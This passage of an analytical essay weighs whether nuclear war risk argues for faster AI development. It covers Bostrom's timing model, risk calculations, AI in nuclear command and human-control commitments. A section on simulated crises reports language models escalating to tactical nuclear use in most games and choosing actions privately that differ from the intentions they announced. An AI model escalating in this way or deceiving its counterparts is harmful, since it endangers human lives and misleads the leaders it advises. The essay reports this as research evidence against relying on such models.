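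To test how much the condition matters, one reader reran Bostrom's basic model with people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best launch date moved from eight months away to eleven years away, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. When people were willing to give up half of their life expectancy, the best delay was at least 28 years in every scenario. Of the replies, this one most weakens the case for haste, because it keeps all of Bostrom's other assumptions and changes only one value, by a modest amount.

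The same reader also pointed out that the model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as killing 97 percent of people for certain to give the rest very long lives. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, and anyone who cares about future generations should think the first is worse, because it usually leaves no one to have descendants. Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, which would count against the second option but not the first.

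Some readers also questioned who would get the 1,400 years. If only 3,000 billionaires did, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Others asked why Bostrom gave so little attention in his main calculations to other routes to longer lives, such as ordinary medical research. He agreed that progress there would be a reason to launch later. He does examine a sudden collapse in the death rate before launch, and finds that this lengthens the best pause, though not dramatically at a 3 percent discount rate.

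### Whether the danger is temporary

An appeal to humanity's long-term future makes a strong case for speed only if superintelligence or wealth would bring today's risk down and keep it down. The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged this assumption with a calculation. Suppose every century has the same value and the same 20 percent risk of extinction. The expected value of the future is then 0.8/0.2, or four centuries' worth. Removing all of this century's risk would raise it to five. If the risk were 1 percent per century, the expected value would rise from 99 to 100. Whatever the risk, making one century perfectly safe adds exactly one century's worth of value, because the dangers of later centuries remain.

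Protecting the future therefore has enormous value only if the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, and Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting this are weak. If superintelligence reduced the extinction risk to 0.01 percent a year, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 more years. To last a million years, it would need to keep the risk at 0.0001 percent a year through every later technology and change of government.

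In Bostrom's formula for choosing between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, the highest acceptable deployment risk is one minus the ratio of the death rate after launch to the rate before it. The same reasoning applies to humanity's extinction rate. If superintelligence removed 99 percent of the yearly extinction risk, launching it would be better than never launching it at any deployment risk below 99 percent. If it removed only 10 percent, because it ended nuclear war but left other dangers in place, the limit would be 10 percent.

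The usual answer is that superintelligence differs from earlier inventions because it could manage every later danger. McAleese, for example, argues that an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. But this follows from how McAleese defines such a system, so it is weak evidence that the first one people build would do this or that governments would let it.

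Thorstad's calculation equally weakens the case for slowing AI to protect humanity's long-term future. If later centuries will be dangerous anyway, surviving the arrival of superintelligence secures a much shorter future than supporters of that case assume, and the interests of people now alive count for more. Bostrom's and Barnett's calculations then become the relevant ones. They weight nuclear war by its expected deaths per year, which come to about 5.5 million using the 2022 experts' rate and the 5-billion toll, compared with 62 million deaths a year from everything else.

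## Whether advanced AI would lower nuclear risk

The risk of nuclear war is a reason to build AI faster only to the extent that AI would reduce that risk, and the systems built on the way to superintelligence could increase it first. Armed forces already use AI, so there is some evidence about systems far short of superintelligence.

### How AI could make war less likely

Most proposals for AI in nuclear command begin with false alarms. American early-warning systems already use partly automated software to detect and track missiles. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could improve how these systems process, check and present data. In Barrett and colleagues' false-alarm model, such improvements would shorten the time operators need to explain an alarm. If the apparent attack came from a submarine off the American coast during a crisis, halving that time would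 cut the share of alarms still unexplained at the leaders' decision deadline from about 40 to 16 percent.

Some false alarms would be harder to catch. In November 1979 a training tape ended up running on a live American warning computer. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic tape contains what the sensors would show in one. But an AI that took its data directly from the satellites and radars would have detected no missiles. Designers can guard against the errors they know about, but the next one may be of a different kind.

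Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, would keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she credits past safety mostly to conservative engineering and warns that accidents now often happen when every part works as specified. In one case, a navy pilot fired a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead, as the test plan required. The software detected an antenna in the way and launched a live missile from a better position instead. AI has improved a lot since 2019, but her objection still applies because good average performance doesn't show how a system will behave in situations that have hardly ever happened.

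AI could also advise leaders as they decide whether to launch. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models can take in more data than people can, faster and without emotion, but that speed and lack of emotion may be weaknesses in a crisis. Lin similarly doubts that anyone without a genuine fear of nuclear war should decide whether to start one.

Other proposals aim to make crises rarer. AI tools might help rivals find a settlement that both prefer to war, or let them inspect each other's arsenals without revealing other secrets. Faster growth might give governments more to lose in a war. Crises account for about half of the mean risk in the false-alarm model, so halving their number would cut that risk by about a quarter. Fewer crises would also reduce the danger of deliberate escalation, which the model leaves out.

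Missile defence would act after a launch. Better interception could save lives and might make a president more willing to wait out a doubtful warning. But a rival might think the defences were meant to protect the country from retaliation after its own first strike, and respond by building more missiles or launching earlier.

### How AI could make war more likely

AI could expose the submarines and mobile missiles that states expect to survive a first strike. Lin warns that AI combined with better sensors might locate submarines, which would make a disarming attack more tempting. The attacker would have to find nearly all of them at about the same time, since a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. But a government that merely feared its submarines could be found might put its other forces on higher alert.

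AI can raise nuclear risk without being part of any nuclear system. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, says that conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites, command links and missiles. American early-warning satellites watch for both conventional and nuclear attacks. If AI directed a strike on these satellites during a conventional war, the other side could mistake it for the start of a nuclear war. SIPRI also expects AI to shorten the time leaders have to decide. If operators explained alarms twice as fast but leaders had half as long to decide, 40 percent of alarms in the example above would again be unexplained at the deadline. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information.

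A government might also attack because it feared what a rival would soon be able to do. If one country were a year or two from an AI that could disable its rival's nuclear forces, it could promise never to use that power, but nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Even if both governments would prefer a deal to a war, the weaker one may act while it still can, perhaps by bombing the data centres that train the AI or the plants that make its chips. Many of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the experts surveyed in 2024 thought a Chinese invasion of the island would more than double the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

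The dangers of advanced AI may well arrive before the benefits. Better warning and verification help only after armed forces have tested and adopted them, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) predicts that this will take years. Fear of a rival's lead can raise the risk sooner, because it depends only on what a country believes its rival is building.

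### Language models in simulated crises

Several studies have tested how language models behave when they play or advise a leader. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The roughly thirty options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one.

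| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14%, both through accidents |

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

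These percentages come from only 14 appearances per model, two of them in a game against itself. The games had winners, and the models' instructions described one of the leaders as inclined to take risks. Accidents happened in 86 percent of games. Payne did not test human players for comparison, though he cites an earlier wargame in which models were more aggressive than national security experts.

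Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint with a different method. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions about what a named country should do, and each question ran five times with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

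Payne's setting probably explains more of the gap between the two studies than game length does, since his models had an opponent to beat and could see themselves losing. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. At that length, even the highest rate of nuclear use that Jensen and colleagues found, 1.9 percent, would give only a 26 percent chance of nuclear use.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. They had no human answers for comparison, and the answer choices did not include negotiating or asking for more information.

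Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed deterrence from the game by giving nuclear weapons to only one of two imaginary countries, so launching them won at no risk. Nine models saw the same nine rounds of history and then chose a move, and only the language of the prompt changed. Some recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine played the game.

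All of this is evidence against relying on such models for advice in a crisis. It is weaker evidence of how AI will change the annual risk of war, because that depends on whether leaders see and follow the advice. The models are also well behind today's best, and later ones could be steadier or more aggressive.

### Human control of launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements. China affirmed the principle jointly with the United States in November 2024, and India did so in February 2026. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026. As of July, the nuclear-armed states had not agreed on definitions and were not discussing how to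 enforce the principle.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have since gone a little further. In September they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

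Commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in scope. The American commitment covers actions that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out, while the joint statement with China covers only the decision to use the weapons. Lin describes a fully automated system that would turn sensor data into a confident recommendation to the president. Such a system would satisfy the narrower kind of commitment, but the president would have only the machine's output to go on, and people tend to defer to computers.

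A commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would not lower the background risk, even if every state kept it, because humans were already in control during every close call on record. It would only prevent the new danger of giving AI that control, which seems limited for now. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which has focused its AI work on intelligence, planning and office work. The Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

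### Twenty years on four paths

Suppose the risk of nuclear war is now 1 percent a year, which is Hellman's estimate and a high one. Suppose also that a rapid transition to advanced AI doubles the risk for five years, then cuts it to a tenth of today's level. These effects of AI are invented, but the example illustrates what the case for faster AI depends on. The calculation treats each year as independent and all wars as equally bad, and it leaves out the danger from AI itself.

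| Path | Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of at least one war in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No transition | 1% throughout | 18.2% |
| Transition now | 2% for 5 years, then 0.1% | 11.0% |
| Ten-year delay, then the same transition | 1% for 10 years, 2% for 5, then 0.1% | 18.7% |
| Ten-year delay, then a calm transition | 1% for 10 years, then 0.1% | 10.5% |

On these assumptions, a fast transition becomes better than none only after about ten and a half years. Delaying the transition without making it safer adds 7.7 percentage points to the risk. To match the fast transition, a delayed one would need an annual risk of about 0.2 percent, instead of 2 percent, during its five dangerous years.

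Small changes to the assumptions can make the fast path riskier than no transition. If the risk quadrupled for five years instead of doubling, the chance of war on the fast path would be 19.7 percent. If the risk only doubled but stayed doubled for ten years, because armed forces were slow to adopt the useful systems, the chance would be 19.1 percent. If AI eventually halved the risk instead of cutting it to a tenth, the chance would be 16.2 percent, only slightly lower than with no transition.

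The 7.7 points must also be weighed against what ten years of safety research would achieve. If one nuclear war in 35 is an existential catastrophe, the delay adds about 0.2 points of existential risk, and research that cut the danger from superintelligence by more than that would justify the wait. For someone who counts only people now alive, and assumes that each war kills 5 billion of them, the delay is as bad as adding 4.7 points of extinction risk, before counting deaths from other causes. Ten years of safety research could plausibly reduce the danger by that much, but this is much harder than reducing it by 0.2 points.

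### Lowering the risk while AI proceeds slowly

Governments could lower the 1 percent risk during a delay. In Barrett and colleagues' model, moving missile submarines away from enemy coasts or lowering alert levels could cut the risk of war from a false alarm by half or more. Lin notes that a country could scrap its silo-based missiles on its own, which would remove the pressure to launch them before an attack arrives. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation and to add automatic barriers to their command systems to stop AI from taking escalatory steps. Chatham House (2023) recommends exercises in which officials imagine that a decision has gone wrong and work out why.

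If such measures halved the risk on every path, the chance of war would be 9.8 percent with a ten-year delay followed by the same dangerous transition, and 5.6 percent on the fast path. Even the delayed path would then be less risky than the fast path without the measures. The delay would add 4.2 percentage points instead of 7.7, so making nuclear forces safer weakens the nuclear argument for hurrying AI.

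Some uses of AI could go ahead during a delay, because software that checks warning data or predicts which missile parts will fail doesn't require superintelligence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group, argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that every nuclear-armed state should review how such systems could fail.

Politics is the main obstacle. Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that nuclear-armed states are responding to the growing danger by adding weapons and defences. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, and France plans a larger arsenal. The centre sees more room for agreement on AI in nuclear systems than on the weapons themselves. Lin is doubtful, because inspectors can count silos in satellite images but can't tell what a computer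 is doing without seeing the code it runs.

The same rivalries would also hold back many of the benefits advocates expect from AI. Two governments would both have to trust an AI inspector before it could verify anything, and both would have to accept a settlement an AI proposed before it could take effect. But either government could scrap its silo missiles or give its leaders more time to decide without the other's consent.
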